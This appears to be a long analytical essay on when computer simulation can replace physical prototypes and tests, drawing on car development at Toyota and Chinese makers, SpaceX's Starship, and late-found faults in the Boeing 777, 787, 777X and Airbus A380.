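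FAA guidance on aircraft seats, AC 20-146, accepts computer models for two main purposes. A manufacturer can use a model to find the worst-case arrangement of a seat, which it then tests physically, or to support approval of a change to a seat that has already passed. If an airline orders the same seat with several options for screens and armrests, the manufacturer may be able to test the worst version and simulate the rest. An entirely new seat still has to start with a physical sled test.

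The FAA treats aircraft structures in much the same way. *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2021), written for NASA, discusses going further by replacing some flight and engine tests. Flight tests are harder to replace than seat tests because many of them take the aircraft close to stalling, where flow predictions are still unreliable.

Mukhopadhaya (2022), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, shows how such a replacement might work. He simulated an FAA certification manoeuvre with an airliner design that has its stabiliser on top of the fin. For this he needed the forces on the aircraft in every condition it might pass through. He took them from a simple program that runs in seconds, from RANS simulations and from tunnel experiments, and combined them with a correction of the form

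better estimate = ρ × cheaper estimate + δ

where ρ and δ can vary with the flight condition. Suppose RANS gives forces of 100 and 50 units in two conditions, and the tunnel gives 94 and 46. With ρ = 0.96 and δ = −2, the formula reproduces both measurements. If RANS gives 80 units in a third condition between them, the corrected estimate is 74.8, and nobody has to run the tunnel again. The correction becomes less certain farther from the measured points, and the method keeps track of this.

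Mukhopadhaya then created hundreds of versions of the aircraft's force data, each slightly different within the estimated uncertainty, and simulated the manoeuvre with each. If 480 out of 500 versions passed, the estimated chance of passing would be 96 per cent. An ordinary simulation would show only that the aircraft passes, even if it barely did.

Designers can use this result before a prototype exists, for example to decide whether the aircraft needs a larger rudder. An authority would have more trouble relying on it, because the 96 per cent depends on the uncertainties included in the calculation. If the turbulence model has an error that those uncertainties don't cover, all 500 versions share it. Checking whether estimates of 96 per cent are right about 96 per cent of the time would require comparing many of them with real flight tests.

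### The tests needed to avoid tests

Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025) argue in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a presentation on approving automated vehicles, that a shift to simulation is inevitable because road testing takes so much time and money. That may be true, but the cost of road tests is no evidence that the simulations are accurate. A company that can't afford many physical tests will also have few results for validating its model.

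A stronger argument is that companies can use a validated model again and again. If a model needs V tests for validation and then saves r tests on each new product, it reduces testing after m products when

m × r > V

Suppose a carmaker runs ten crash tests to validate a simulation, which then avoids four tests for each car it develops, after allowing for the remaining physical check. By the third car, it has avoided twelve tests, more than the ten it ran for validation. If it develops only one car of that kind, it runs ten tests to avoid four. It can reduce the number of new crash tests needed for validation by testing parts instead, or by using results it already has, as BMW did.

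If the third car has a new kind of joint, the company may have to add several tests to V before the model covers it, though the old results for steel, airbags and tyres still apply. The amount of testing that simulation can save over a series of products therefore depends on how much each product differs from the last.

The 2012 Sandia challenge provides some of the better public evidence of how well models predict the behaviour of a new design. Sandia chose a shape nobody had tested and a steel that most participants were unlikely to know. The organisers concluded that engineers can't calculate the fracture properties of structural metals from basic physics and have to measure them. The teams had standard measurements of the steel and four months to work, but only one of the thirteen correctly predicted how far the slot in the test piece would open before the second crack.

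## Deciding how many prototypes to build

A good crash model can make a crash test unnecessary, but carmakers build prototypes in rounds, and they can skip a whole round only if no department still needs the cars. Some have skipped rounds by changing when their engineers look for problems. Others cut too many prototypes and later started building more again.

### Front-loading

*The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 2000) describes two main ways of front-loading, or dealing with problems earlier. One is to pass on lessons from earlier projects, for example through "postmortems", written records of what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. The other is to find and solve problems faster by using simulation early and physical prototypes late, when their greater realism matters most. The paper's examples include Boeing and Chrysler,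 which used digital mock-ups (complete three-dimensional assemblies on a computer) to find parts that would collide.

Problems found early are cheaper to fix because less depends on the faulty part. Alexander (2009), in *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis*, cites studies in which the cost of correcting a problem in a car rises up to tenfold with each phase of development. He also describes a team that wanted to make a cabin two decibels quieter by changing the radius of a windscreen pillar by 2 mm. The company refused because it had already committed money to the tools. Alexander worked for a company that sells airflow software, so he had a commercial interest in early simulation, but his example is plausible.

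*AUTOMOBILES* (Fujimoto and Takeishi, 2001) reports that around 2000, the leading Japanese carmakers aimed to solve about 80 per cent of problems before building the first prototype. Meeting that target would cut the number of prototype rounds by less than 80 per cent. Suppose a new car has 100 problems, each round finds 60 per cent of those that remain, and the company wants no more than five left at the start of production. It needs four rounds, which leave 40, 16, 6 and then 3 problems. If engineers solve 80 problems before the first prototype, it needs two rounds, which leave 8 and then 3. The real saving may be smaller, because the 20 problems that simulation missed are probably harder to find than the other 80.

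### Toyota's move from five rounds to two

Toyota's record shows a fall in the number of rounds. Muto (武藤, 2005), in *トヨタの製品開発システムと競争力*, a study of Toyota's development system, compares its process in the 1980s, using a Celica as the example, with the one it used in the late 1990s:

| | 1980s | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of design prototypes | 3 | 1 |
| Rounds of production trials | 2 | 1 |
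| Dies for the prototypes | Separate prototype dies | Production dies, in some cases |
| Start of detailed design to production | About 30 months | About 18 months |

The number of design changes also fell by half. Toyota had set the 18-month target in 1994 and met it with the Vitz in 1999 and the Corolla in 2000. The bB took only 13 months, but it was one of four cars that Toyota derived from the Vitz, so its engineers did not have to develop a new platform (the shared underbody and main mechanical parts). Toyota reports that its Japanese models took an average of 17.5 months from design approval to production in 1998–2001 and 12.6 months from 2002.

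Simulation was only one reason for this. In 1992 Toyota reorganised its engineers into development centres, which halved the number of departments each car's chief engineer had to coordinate. Teams of designers, production engineers and suppliers then worked on each module together. For example, they designed the wiring at the same time as the body instead of waiting for the body to be finished, as they had before. Toyota also shared more parts and platforms between models.

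Its suppliers became faster too. Muto interviewed a die maker that had cut its delivery time from more than three months to less than two. The die maker had bought a three-dimensional design and machining system in 1986, but took about ten years to stop using physical master models altogether. It first had to extend the software, buy machines and learn to cut the dies directly from the data. Parts suppliers halved their development times over roughly the same period.

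In *Japanese Automobile Product Development in the 1990s*, Fujimoto (1997) credits overlapping tasks and a different division of work as well as front-loading. *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, goes further and finds "nothing remarkable" about Toyota's design and simulation software.

An international comparison of 74 car projects at 22 companies supports this view (Nobeoka and Fujimoto [延岡 and 藤本], 2004, *製品開発の組織能力*). In the late 1990s the American projects in the sample made all their final drawings in three dimensions, while the Japanese projects made only 49 per cent that way. Yet the Japanese projects needed far fewer engineering hours. At one Japanese company, engineers from different departments covered the walls of a room with flat drawings and went through them together, looking for parts that would collide. Three-dimensional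 software may still have helped, since the Japanese projects that used more three-dimensional data seemed to be more productive, but there were only seven of them.

### What the 20 months leave out

The Japanese lead times that fell from about 30 months to about 20 cover only part of a programme, starting when the company approves the styling. Nobeoka and Fujimoto measured from the first work on the concept to the start of sales, and adjusted for differences such as car size and the share of new parts. By this measure, Japanese projects took 50 months in the early 1990s and 45 in the late 1990s, a reduction of only a tenth.

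Both figures can be right because the Japanese companies used much of the time they saved to approve the styling later. A design approved 20 months before launch is more likely to match buyers' tastes than one approved 30 months before, but approving it later did not bring the car to market ten months sooner. Two development times are therefore comparable only if both are measured from the same starting point.

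Across all regions, the average number of prototype cars per project rose from 83 in 1990–1994 to 188 in 1995–1999, with the larger increases in Europe and the United States. Nobeoka and Fujimoto link the rise to stricter safety and environmental rules. *MIT Sloan Management Review* had found no significant fall in prototypes across a similar set of projects, and these averages make it even less likely that a fall went undetected. But they do not contradict Toyota's record, because a company can build more cars in fewer rounds.

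### The value of one more prototype

A company can decide whether to build another prototype by comparing its cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. The prototype is worth building if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that it will catch a serious fault, L the extra cost of finding that fault later, and C the cost of the prototype, including any delay. Suppose it costs $6 million and has a 20 per cent chance of catching a fault that would later cost $50 million. The expected saving is 0.20 × 50, or $10 million, so the company should build it. It would break even at a chance of 6 / 50, or 12 per cent.

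Delay may account for most of the $6 million. If the car costs $1 million and each week of waiting costs another $1 million, a five-week wait makes up the rest. A company whose engineers can do other work while they wait might pay only the $1 million, and a 2 per cent chance of catching the fault would then be enough to justify building the prototype.

Better models reduce the value of a prototype because fewer faults remain for it to reveal. The 20 per cent is the product of two chances, say a 25 per cent chance that the design still has the fault after simulation and an 80 per cent chance that the prototype would reveal it. If a better crash or airflow model detects half of the faults that simulation now misses, the first chance falls to 12.5 per cent and p falls to 10 per cent. The prototype then saves an expected $5 million but costs $6 million, so the company should skip it.

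If someone also finds a way to build and test the prototype for $3 million, it is worth building again. Better simulation therefore reduces the number of prototypes worth building, while cheaper prototyping increases it. An AI system that improved both might leave the number unchanged while making the product better.

The rule also gives a number of prototypes, because each one that finds nothing makes the next less useful. In the original example, if the first prototype reveals no fault, the chance that the design still has one drops from 25 per cent to about 6. A second prototype would catch it 80 per cent of the time, for an expected saving of $2.5 million:

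| Prototype | Chance that a fault remains | Expected saving | Worth building at $6 million? | Worth building at $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| Second, if the first finds nothing | 6.3% | $2.5 million | No | Yes |
| Third, if the first two find nothing | 1.3% | $0.5 million | No | No |

This assumes that each prototype has a fresh chance of revealing the fault. If engineers put the second car through the same tests as the first, they will probably miss the same things, so they gain more by driving it somewhere else or loading it differently. If the first prototype reveals a fault, they may need the second to check the fix.

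The hardest number to get is p. A company that has kept postmortems can count how often past prototypes caught an expensive fault. If this happened in four of 20 similar programmes, the best estimate is 20 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 per cent. The break-even point of 12 per cent lies inside that range, so engineers still have to use their judgement, especially about whether the new design resembles the old ones.

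A prototype also doesn't reveal every fault in the design. Alexander points out that mechanics build it by hand and may align two parts more carefully than a factory would. They also use parts from an older model where the new ones are not ready, and the design keeps changing while they work. Two of the engineers he interviewed had each seen a wind-noise problem on a prototype that a colleague dismissed because the car was "not representative", and both times the noise came back in production.

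Early prototypes are also the most expensive. Alexander describes a car that needed 120 physical crash tests. The vehicles cost €450,000 each at the start of development and €5,000 once the factory was making them. It therefore makes sense to replace the early cars with simulation first, as BMW did when it skipped a round of crash prototypes, and to keep crashing some of the cheaper later ones.

Finally, the rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion the same as a certain loss of $50 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss, or whose product might kill people, should build more prototypes than the rule recommends.

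### Toyota puts more people in real cars

Toyota later decided that it had cut back too far on physical prototypes. Brian Lyons, a safety and quality manager at its American sales company, told Machine Design that Toyota had saved money by using more simulation and building fewer prototypes, but then "started seeing problems we never had before". In Gordon's *Digital Prototypes?*, Lyons gives the example of the 2001–2003 Prius. Its engine had run without trouble for hundreds of thousands of simulated miles. After the cars had been on the road for several years, certain American fuels left carbon deposits on the throttle body, which controls the engine's air supply, and the check-engine light kept coming on. Toyota had to extend the warranty.

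Toyota increased the number of physical evaluations for the Highlander, a sport utility vehicle. Quality staff, product planners and even marketing people drove the cars in real conditions. According to Lyons, the Highlander had fewer problems than any car Toyota had launched before, and warranty claims continued to fall on later models developed the same way. But he gives no numbers, and Toyota may have changed other things at the same time.

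The Prius is also a weaker argument for prototypes than it seems. The deposits took years to cause trouble, so a prototype driven for a few months might have missed them too. The simulation lacked American fuel, and a long engine test with that fuel might have revealed the problem. Lyons's other examples are more convincing. Americans drive more on gravel and at high speed than the Japanese do, and some European roads have very rough stone surfaces. Engineers can add a gravel road to a simulation easily enough once they know that customers drive on one, but someone has to go there first to find out.

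Toyota kept its simulations, so it was correcting its mix of methods. The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover went in the other direction and aimed to stop building early physical prototypes by 2020. In 2024 it was still testing late prototypes of the electric Range Rover on frozen lakes in Sweden. The target did not cover late prototypes, so these tests don't show that the company missed it, but a company that meets such a target can still do a lot of physical testing.

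### Chinese programmes of 18 to 24 months

Chinese carmakers are widely credited with developing new cars in about 18 to 24 months, compared with three to five years at older companies. Part of the gap may come from measuring from different starting points. If the 18 months start when the company approves the styling, they match Toyota's time for the Vitz in 1999. If they start with the first work on the concept, they are less than half the 45 months that Japanese projects took in the 1990s.

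Even a real reduction to 18 months does not require better simulation. Take the earlier example of a 30-month programme, with four prototype cycles of six months and six months of fixed tests:

| Change | Calculation | Programme time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 6 + 6 | 30 |
| Reusing a platform removes one cycle | 3 × 6 + 6 | 24 |
| Longer working hours cut each cycle to five months | 3 × 5 + 6 | 21 |
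| The company halves the fixed tests | 3 × 5 + 3 | 18 |

The figures are invented, but a carmaker could make each change with the software it already has. Longer hours can have a large effect on the engineering. The Chinese 996 schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, comes to 72 hours, or 1.8 times a 40-hour week. But longer hours don't speed up a supplier's furnace or a corrosion test that already runs day and night.

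A company without a platform to reuse needs more time. The electronics maker Xiaomi announced in March 2021 that it would build cars and launched its first, the SU7, in March 2024. Three years is very fast for a newcomer but twice as long as 18 months.

Being able to fix faults after launch also reduces the value of catching them with a prototype. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 SU7s because of a weakness in their driver-assistance system, and fixed them with an over-the-air software update. Suppose such an update reduces the later cost of a fault from $50 million to $2 million. A prototype with a 20 per cent chance of catching the fault then saves only $0.4 million on average, and a company that considers only its own costs will skip the prototype if it costs more than that. Customers bear the risk until the update arrives, and that risk may be serious if the fault affects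 steering or braking. Software updates also cannot repair physical faults such as a weak weld.

A Western company that wants to copy these programmes therefore needs to know how much each cause contributes. It could buy the simulation software within weeks, but a platform takes years to develop. Longer working hours or lighter testing may be illegal or unacceptable to its customers.

### SpaceX's Starship

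SpaceX has made the opposite choice with Starship, a very large rocket that it intends to reuse. It builds prototypes on something like a production line and expects to lose many of them. Between December 2020 and May 2021 it flew five prototypes of the upper stage to a height of about 10 kilometres or more. The first four were destroyed and the fifth landed intact. Between April 2023 and October 2025 it flew the complete rocket eleven times, and the upper stage made a controlled splashdown on five of those flights.

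Several flights revealed faults that earlier tests and calculations had missed. Before the first complete flight, SpaceX fired the booster's engines on the ground at about half thrust and concluded that the concrete under the launch pad would survive one launch. At full power the engines dug a crater and threw debris over a wide area. On the seventh flight, in January 2025, the upper stage caught fire and broke up. SpaceX's investigation found that the stage had probably vibrated several times more strongly in flight than in testing, which put extra stress on the propulsion system and caused leaks. The company then changed the hardware and ran a longer engine test on the ground. It lost the next upper stage at almost the same point in the flight, but attributed that loss to a different cause.

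The vibration is a good example of a fault that is hard to find any other way. It depended on the engines, pipes, propellant and structure acting together under conditions that no ground stand fully reproduces. Even accurate models of each part might not have predicted it.

This way of working is expensive. SpaceX said in a 2023 court filing that it had invested more than $3 billion in Starship and its Texas site since 2014, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected to spend about $2 billion more on the programme that year. Those sums include factories and launch pads, so dividing them by the number of flights would greatly overstate the cost of one prototype. The rule still favours flying, because this new p is high for a rocket. If each flight has a 60 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would later destroy a rocket and cargo worth $500 million, each flight is worth up to $300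 million.

A steady supply of rockets also didn't make the cycles very short. The eleven flights were three months apart on average, and almost seven months passed between the first and second while SpaceX rebuilt the pad and the authorities reviewed the accident. Building rockets twice as fast would have saved little of that time.

### Which products suit which approach

Building few prototypes works best for a product much like its predecessors, such as a steel car on an existing platform, because the company has a fair idea from past projects of which problems prototypes still reveal.

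Building many prototypes makes sense when the product is new, one unit costs little compared with a later failure, and nobody is on board when it breaks. An airliner meets at most the first condition, so its makers test coupons, panels and wing boxes before they risk a complete aircraft. SpaceX could accept in-flight failures of Starship because it carried no crew and flew mostly over water, though the debris still forced airliners to change course.

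A small factory robot would usually meet all three conditions, so its maker could build 20 arms with different joints, run them until they fail and keep the best design. If other robots build the arms, each prototype would cost even less.

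## Problems found late in digitally designed airliners

An airliner's maker has to find most of the faults before it builds anything, because it can't build 20 complete aircraft and run them until they break. Since the 1990s, one of its main tools has been the digital mock-up, which shows whether the parts fit. Boeing first relied on one for the 777, and it worked well. Airbus and Boeing had better software for the A380, the 787 and the 777X, but all three aircraft had expensive problems that were discovered late.

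### The Boeing 777

Before the 777, Boeing used full-size physical mock-ups to check whether pipes, cables and ducts would fit around the structure. Glende (1997), the 777's chief engineer for systems, reports in *The Boeing 777* that colliding and badly fitting parts had been a major cause of design changes on earlier programmes.

For the 777, engineers drew each part as a solid object in the coordinates of the whole aircraft. They began with a simple envelope, refined it into the exact shape, and shared each version with the other teams. Software could then look for parts that occupied the same space. Another Boeing paper, *The BOEING 777*, describes a viewer called FlyThru that could display up to 15,000 solids at once. These form about 112 million pairs, too many to compare in detail. Such programs usually put an imaginary box around each part first. Two parts can collide only if their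 boxes overlap in all three directions, so the program can quickly rule out nearly all the pairs and compare exact shapes only for the rest.

Engineers also used the digital assembly to find parts that were too close together and places that a mechanic couldn't reach. They held five formal reviews during the two-year design phase. According to *The Boeing 777 and how computer aided design changed the face of* (2020), an article by the recruitment firm NES Fircroft, Boeing still built one physical mock-up, of the nose, because it doubted the software. The parts fitted, and Boeing cancelled the other mock-ups.

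Boeing aimed to halve the changes, errors and rework that followed the release of the 777's drawings. Glende reports that they were about 60 to 90 per cent lower than on the 767. On a typical 777, four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines needed rework because they didn't fit, compared with hundreds on an aircraft designed without digital models.

These are Boeing's own figures, and the software was not the only cause. Boeing also formed joint teams of designers, production staff and often airline representatives, with 238 teams at the peak. Glende calls these teams absolutely essential. Toyota's shorter development times had a similar mix of causes.

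The digital mock-up saved money mainly in the factory. During development, a digital part took about 60 per cent more effort than the equivalent flat drawing, partly because the computers sometimes took minutes to respond. Glende projected a saving of 15 to 20 per cent in the cost of the whole programme, which Boeing had planned around 300 aircraft. A company that built only a few aircraft might have lost money on the same methods.

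The 777 took longer to reach airlines than the 767 had. Boeing needed about 55 months from its launch in October 1990 to the first delivery in May 1995, compared with about 49 months for the 767. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 777 had to qualify for ETOPS, the approval for long flights far from any airport, as soon as it entered service. Earlier twin-engine aircraft had needed two years of airline service before they could get this approval.

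Boeing also kept its physical tests. It loaded one airframe until the wing broke and fatigue-tested another. It ran the engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground and built a laboratory with real wiring, generators and cockpit equipment. The version with Pratt & Whitney engines then made almost 1,600 flights in nearly a year, in what Glende calls the most extensive flight test programme ever. The digital mock-up had replaced a physical mock-up, which could show whether parts fitted but not whether they were strong enough or would last.

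There were also early signs of trouble. Glende writes that engineers sometimes spent many hours refining an installation and then had to start again because a requirement or analysis arrived late or another team's data were missing.

### The Airbus A380

Airbus had a much worse case of this problem with the A380. The aircraft contains about 500 km of wiring, which engineers designed at several sites. The French and British sites used version 5 of the design program CATIA, while the German and Spanish sites still used version 4. The two versions stored shapes differently, so a change at one site did not reliably reach the others.

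Airbus discovered the result during final assembly in Toulouse, when mechanics installing the wiring in fuselage sections from Hamburg found that many bundles were too short to reach their connectors. A clash check is poorly suited to finding this problem. A metal pipe has a fixed shape, but the length of a wire depends on its route. If another team moves a frame and the wires have to go 10 cm out and 10 cm back to get around it, the bundle has to be 20 cm longer. Airbus had also used a lot of aluminium wire, which is lighter than copper but can't bend as sharply.

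Mechanics wired about the first two dozen A380s largely by hand while Airbus moved its sites to compatible software. The first A380 reached Singapore Airlines in October 2007, about a year and a half later than first planned. EADS, then Airbus's parent company, expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. Airbus said the delays happened because it had introduced the three-dimensional mock-up of the wiring late and the people using it were still learning.

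The A380's wing caused much less trouble than its wiring, although it failed its most important test. Airbus had calculated the wing's strength with finite element models. In February 2006, as jacks bent it upwards, the wing broke between the engines at about 1.45 times limit load, roughly 3 per cent short of the required 1.5. Airbus added about 30 kg of reinforcement and used the test measurements to correct its calculations. The authorities certified the aircraft that December, while wiring problems were still holding up deliveries, so the wing failure probably caused no delay.

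Another problem appeared only after four years of airline service. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 burst in flight. While engineers were repairing the damage, they found small cracks, unrelated to the engine failure, in brackets inside the wing. Each aircraft has about 4,000 of these brackets, which attach the ribs to the skin. Airbus blamed its choice of aluminium alloy, the stress left in the brackets when mechanics pulled parts together during assembly, and changes in temperature.

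A structural model normally assumes that parts fit without force, so it leaves out the stress from assembly unless someone adds it. A fatigue test may also miss the problem, because the rig repeats the loads of a flight but usually not the cold at cruising altitude. EADS charged about €250 million to its 2012 accounts for the repairs, and airlines had to take aircraft out of service for inspection and new parts.

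### The Boeing 787

By the time it developed the 787, Boeing was simulating the assembly process as well as the finished assembly. In December 2006 it ran a virtual final assembly that combined all the suppliers' designs in one model. Around 3,000 employees and suppliers watched part of it, according to FlightGlobal. Officials said the system had cut typical costs by about 20 per cent and taken a year off production (Taipei Times, 2006). They expected the first flight in the summer of 2007 and the first deliveries in 2008.

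The 787 first flew in December 2009, and Boeing delivered the first one in September 2011. Simulation may still have saved Boeing a year, but nobody can check how long the programme would have taken without it, and the delays were far longer than a year.

Most of the delay before the 787's first flight came from suppliers and production. Boeing had traditionally designed about 70 per cent of an aircraft itself, according to Design News, but for the 787 it gave design responsibility to its main suppliers and concentrated on integration. They all used the same design software, so Boeing avoided the A380's problem. But several suppliers sent unfinished sections, and virtual assembly was little help with these because it shows whether complete sections will fit. The industry was also short of fasteners, and temporary ones held parts of the first 787 together when Boeing presented it to the public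 in July 2007.

In the spring of 2009, Boeing found an error in its structural calculations. During the static test described earlier, composite layers separated where the wing joins the body. Long stiffeners along the inside of the wing's upper skin end at this joint, where their load passes into the fittings of the centre section. The load concentrated at their ends more than the model had predicted and pulled the layers apart. The damage affected fewer than 20 small spots on each side.

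Boeing announced the problem on 23 June 2009, about a week before the planned first flight. Mechanics reshaped the ends of the stiffeners and added fittings, and Boeing repeated the test before the aircraft flew in December. Fixing and retesting the joint delayed the first flight by about five and a half months. The flight was already almost two years late, so the modelling error caused roughly a fifth of the total delay.

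It also shows how slow a small physical correction can be. The engineers could probably calculate a new stiffener shape in days or weeks, but they then had to make the parts, install them in the cramped space inside finished wings, and load the test airframe again.

The 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries, one of which starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On 7 January 2013, that battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, the other battery failed in an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

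Boeing had calculated that a cell in the battery would vent, meaning release gas or liquid, about once in 10 million flight hours. Investigators at the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared this with the actual record of two events in less than 52,000 hours:

52,000 / 2 = 26,000 hours per event

10,000,000 / 26,000 ≈ 385

Two events in 52,000 hours is about 385 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to measure a rate accurately, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. At the predicted rate, Boeing should have expected 0.0052 events in that time, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 74,000. Japanese investigators (JTSB, 2014) later counted three events in less than 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

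The prediction relied on failure records of similar batteries, and the JTSB considers this reliance probably inappropriate. According to *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, the records apparently covered 14,000 cells, equivalent to 1,750 eight-cell batteries. By the earlier formula, showing a failure rate of one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million operating hours without a failure, or roughly two years of continuous running for each battery. The records may therefore have been extensive enough, but they came from other cells in other uses, and more records of the same sort would not have helped.

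A second mistake made the consequences worse. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire. In Boston the heat spread to the other seven cells. The NTSB found that Boeing had not stated this assumption openly, justified it, or considered what would happen if it were wrong.

Physical tests had not exposed the mistake. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, did not test it under the most severe conditions it could meet in service, and the battery it tested differed from the final design. The FAA's special rules for the 787 required a design that prevented uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. But the agency's engineers did not recognise that overheating could spread from cell to cell, so they did not ask for a test of that.

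Investigators who visited the GS Yuasa factory also found faults in production. Welding left debris that could cause a short circuit, and inspections could not reliably detect the debris. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to supply the electrical subsystem, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa, which made the cells.

The FAA grounded the American 787s for three months, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing enclosed the battery in a steel box with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. This limits the damage if a cell fails, but does not prevent the failure. A cell vented in another 787 at Tokyo in January 2014, and the failure did not spread to the whole battery.

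### The Boeing 777X

Boeing launched the 777X in 2013, with a new composite wing, new engines and a metal fuselage derived from the 777's. Boeing had decades of data on such fuselages, but in the final static test in September 2019, the fuselage tore open behind the wing at about 99 per cent of ultimate load. Boeing planned to strengthen the area and use calculations, instead of repeating the whole test, to show that the change was sufficient. The damage had little effect on the schedule because engine problems had already delayed the first flight to 2020.

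In August 2024, mechanics inspecting a test aircraft after a flight found a broken thrust link, one of the parts that transfer the engine's thrust to the aircraft. They then found cracks in the same part on two other test aircraft. The steady thrust on such a link is easy to calculate, but the link also vibrates with the engine. Fatigue life depends so steeply on stress that a modest error in calculating the vibration can mean a link predicted to last a long time fails early. Boeing stopped test flights until January 2025. In October 2024 it also postponed the first delivery from 2025 to 2026, citing the pause in flying and a strike.

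A year later Boeing postponed the delivery again, to 2027, and charged another $4.9 billion to the programme. That charge was the main reason for the $5.3 billion quarterly loss mentioned in UA.News' *Boeing receives certification for 737-7 and 737-10, narrows loss*. The company attributed this delay to slow progress with certification and reported no new structural fault.

At the end of November 2026 the FAA had still not certified the 777X. By July, Boeing's test fleet had made about 1,700 flights totalling more than 4,800 hours, but Boeing had finished only about half of the planned certification tests (Spider's Web, *Boeing 777X wreszcie nadlatuje. Gigantyczny samolot ma zmienić podróże na długich trasach*, 2026). The remaining work includes another phase of certification flights, ETOPS tests and reliability tests. Boeing has said it won't deliver any aircraft until the ETOPS approval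 is complete (Up in the Sky, *Boeing-CEO over 777X*, 2026).

The latest obstacle is a seal in the GE9X engine that was not durable enough. GE Aerospace shipped the first improved seals in August, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, but the FAA has to approve the change before Boeing can finish the ETOPS tests. Boeing has told Lufthansa, the first customer, that its aircraft will not arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Lufthansa now hopes for the second quarter, though *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) reports that Boeing has not guaranteed this either. Emirates does not expect its first aircraft until the end of 2027, according to flightlevel.be's *Emirates verwacht eerste B777-9 pas eind 2027*.

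In October, Boeing was still aiming to deliver up to 15 777-9s in 2027 (*Boeing stellt Airlines 2027 bis zu 15 777-9 in Aussicht*, 2026). That now looks optimistic, as the description of Aviation Week's November podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* mentions "yet another delay". Boeing originally planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2020.

Test flights account for little of the lost time. The Pratt & Whitney version of the 777 flew 3,600 test hours in nearly a year. At that rate, the 777X's 4,800 hours would have taken about 16 months, but Boeing needed six and a half years. Boeing presumably spent most of that time waiting for redesigned parts, analyses or permission to continue, and the pandemic and the strike also took up some of it. The FAA also became stricter after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

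### Sorting the causes

The problems have four kinds of direct cause, and several also had causes outside the engineers' models:

| Problem | Direct cause | How it came to light | Known faults outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A380 wiring | Inconsistent data between sites | Final assembly | Management allowed incompatible software |
| A380 wing | Local strength too low | Static test | None |
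| A380 brackets | Damage that appears with use | Unrelated repair | Stress from assembly |
| 787 wing joint | Local detail modelled wrongly | Static test | None |
| 787 batteries | Failure mode assumed away | Fires in airline service | Poor cell production and supervision |
| 777X fuselage | Local strength too low | Static test | None |
| 777X thrust links | Damage that appears with use | Inspection after a test flight | Unclear |

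The engineers working on the A380's wiring needed current data from the other sites, which more accurate physics simulation would not have given them. A manager could have ensured they had it by making everyone change software before detailed design began. Changing earlier would have required time and training, but it would probably have cost far less than €4.8 billion.

Strength errors in small areas are the clearest faults of simulation. A model of a whole wing has to simplify the ends of stiffeners and the edges of openings, so it can miscalculate the stress at one corner even when the average stress is right. Engineers can reduce these errors by using finer models, if they know which corners to refine, and by testing parts that include the same detail. Faster computers should help here more than anywhere else, because engineers could model many more corners in detail.

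Nobody assessing the battery asked what would happen if one cell heated the next, so more computing would not have improved the assessment. Calculating the heat flow might have revealed the danger, as might deliberately making one cell fail in a complete battery. Someone outside the project could have helped by looking for unstated assumptions. An AI system might help with that too, but it would need the real test conditions and the contractors' data, which were spread over three companies.

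Cracks and worn seals are the hardest problems to find early. Engineers can test parts for longer before fitting them to an aircraft, but they need to know roughly what loads, temperatures and vibrations to apply. The thrust links broke during flight tests, before any airline had the aircraft, but the A380 brackets cracked after years of airline service, when the repair had to cover a whole fleet.

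Pure modelling errors caused less disruption than other problems. Fixing the A380's wing took 30 kg of metal, and the 777X's fuselage caused no obvious delay. The 787's joint was more serious, but it accounted for much less of the delay than the unfinished sections and missing fasteners. Anyone forecasting that better simulation will remove most delays from an aircraft programme would have to explain how it prevents trouble with suppliers, software, strikes and approval. AI may help with some of these, but by planning or supervising work rather than by solving structural models faster.

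### Whether digital design causes late surprises

The 777 was not troubled, and older aircraft also had problems that were found late, so the four troubled programmes do not by themselves show that digital design causes such problems. Lockheed designed both the Electra and the C-5A without anything like a digital mock-up. The Electra, a propeller airliner, entered service in January 1959, and within 15 months two of them had lost a wing in flight because a vibration of the engines and propellers spread to the wing. In 1969 the wing of the C-5A, a military transport, broke below ultimate load in a static test, and the US Air Force later had to replace the wings of the whole fleet.

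Finding a fault in a ground test is partly a success, because the test is meant to catch faults before the aircraft carries passengers, but the company still has to fix the fault properly. In May 1970, a cargo door burst open during a ground pressure test of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. McDonnell Douglas changed the door, but not adequately. A door came off in flight in 1972, and in 1974 the same failure caused a crash near Paris that killed 346 people. Airbus and Boeing handled their static-test failures well by comparison.

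A structure can fail a static test by 1 or 3 per cent even if the model used to design it was good. Extra strength adds weight, so designers try to stay close to the requirement. Suppose their predictions of strength have a standard deviation of 3 per cent. If they aim 3 per cent above ultimate load, the structure has about a 16 per cent chance of breaking below that load. If better models reduce the standard deviation to 1 per cent, and the designers then aim only 1 per cent above, the aircraft is lighter but the chance of failure is the same. Carmakers made a similar choice when they used better crash models to pass more crash tests rather than to build fewer prototypes.

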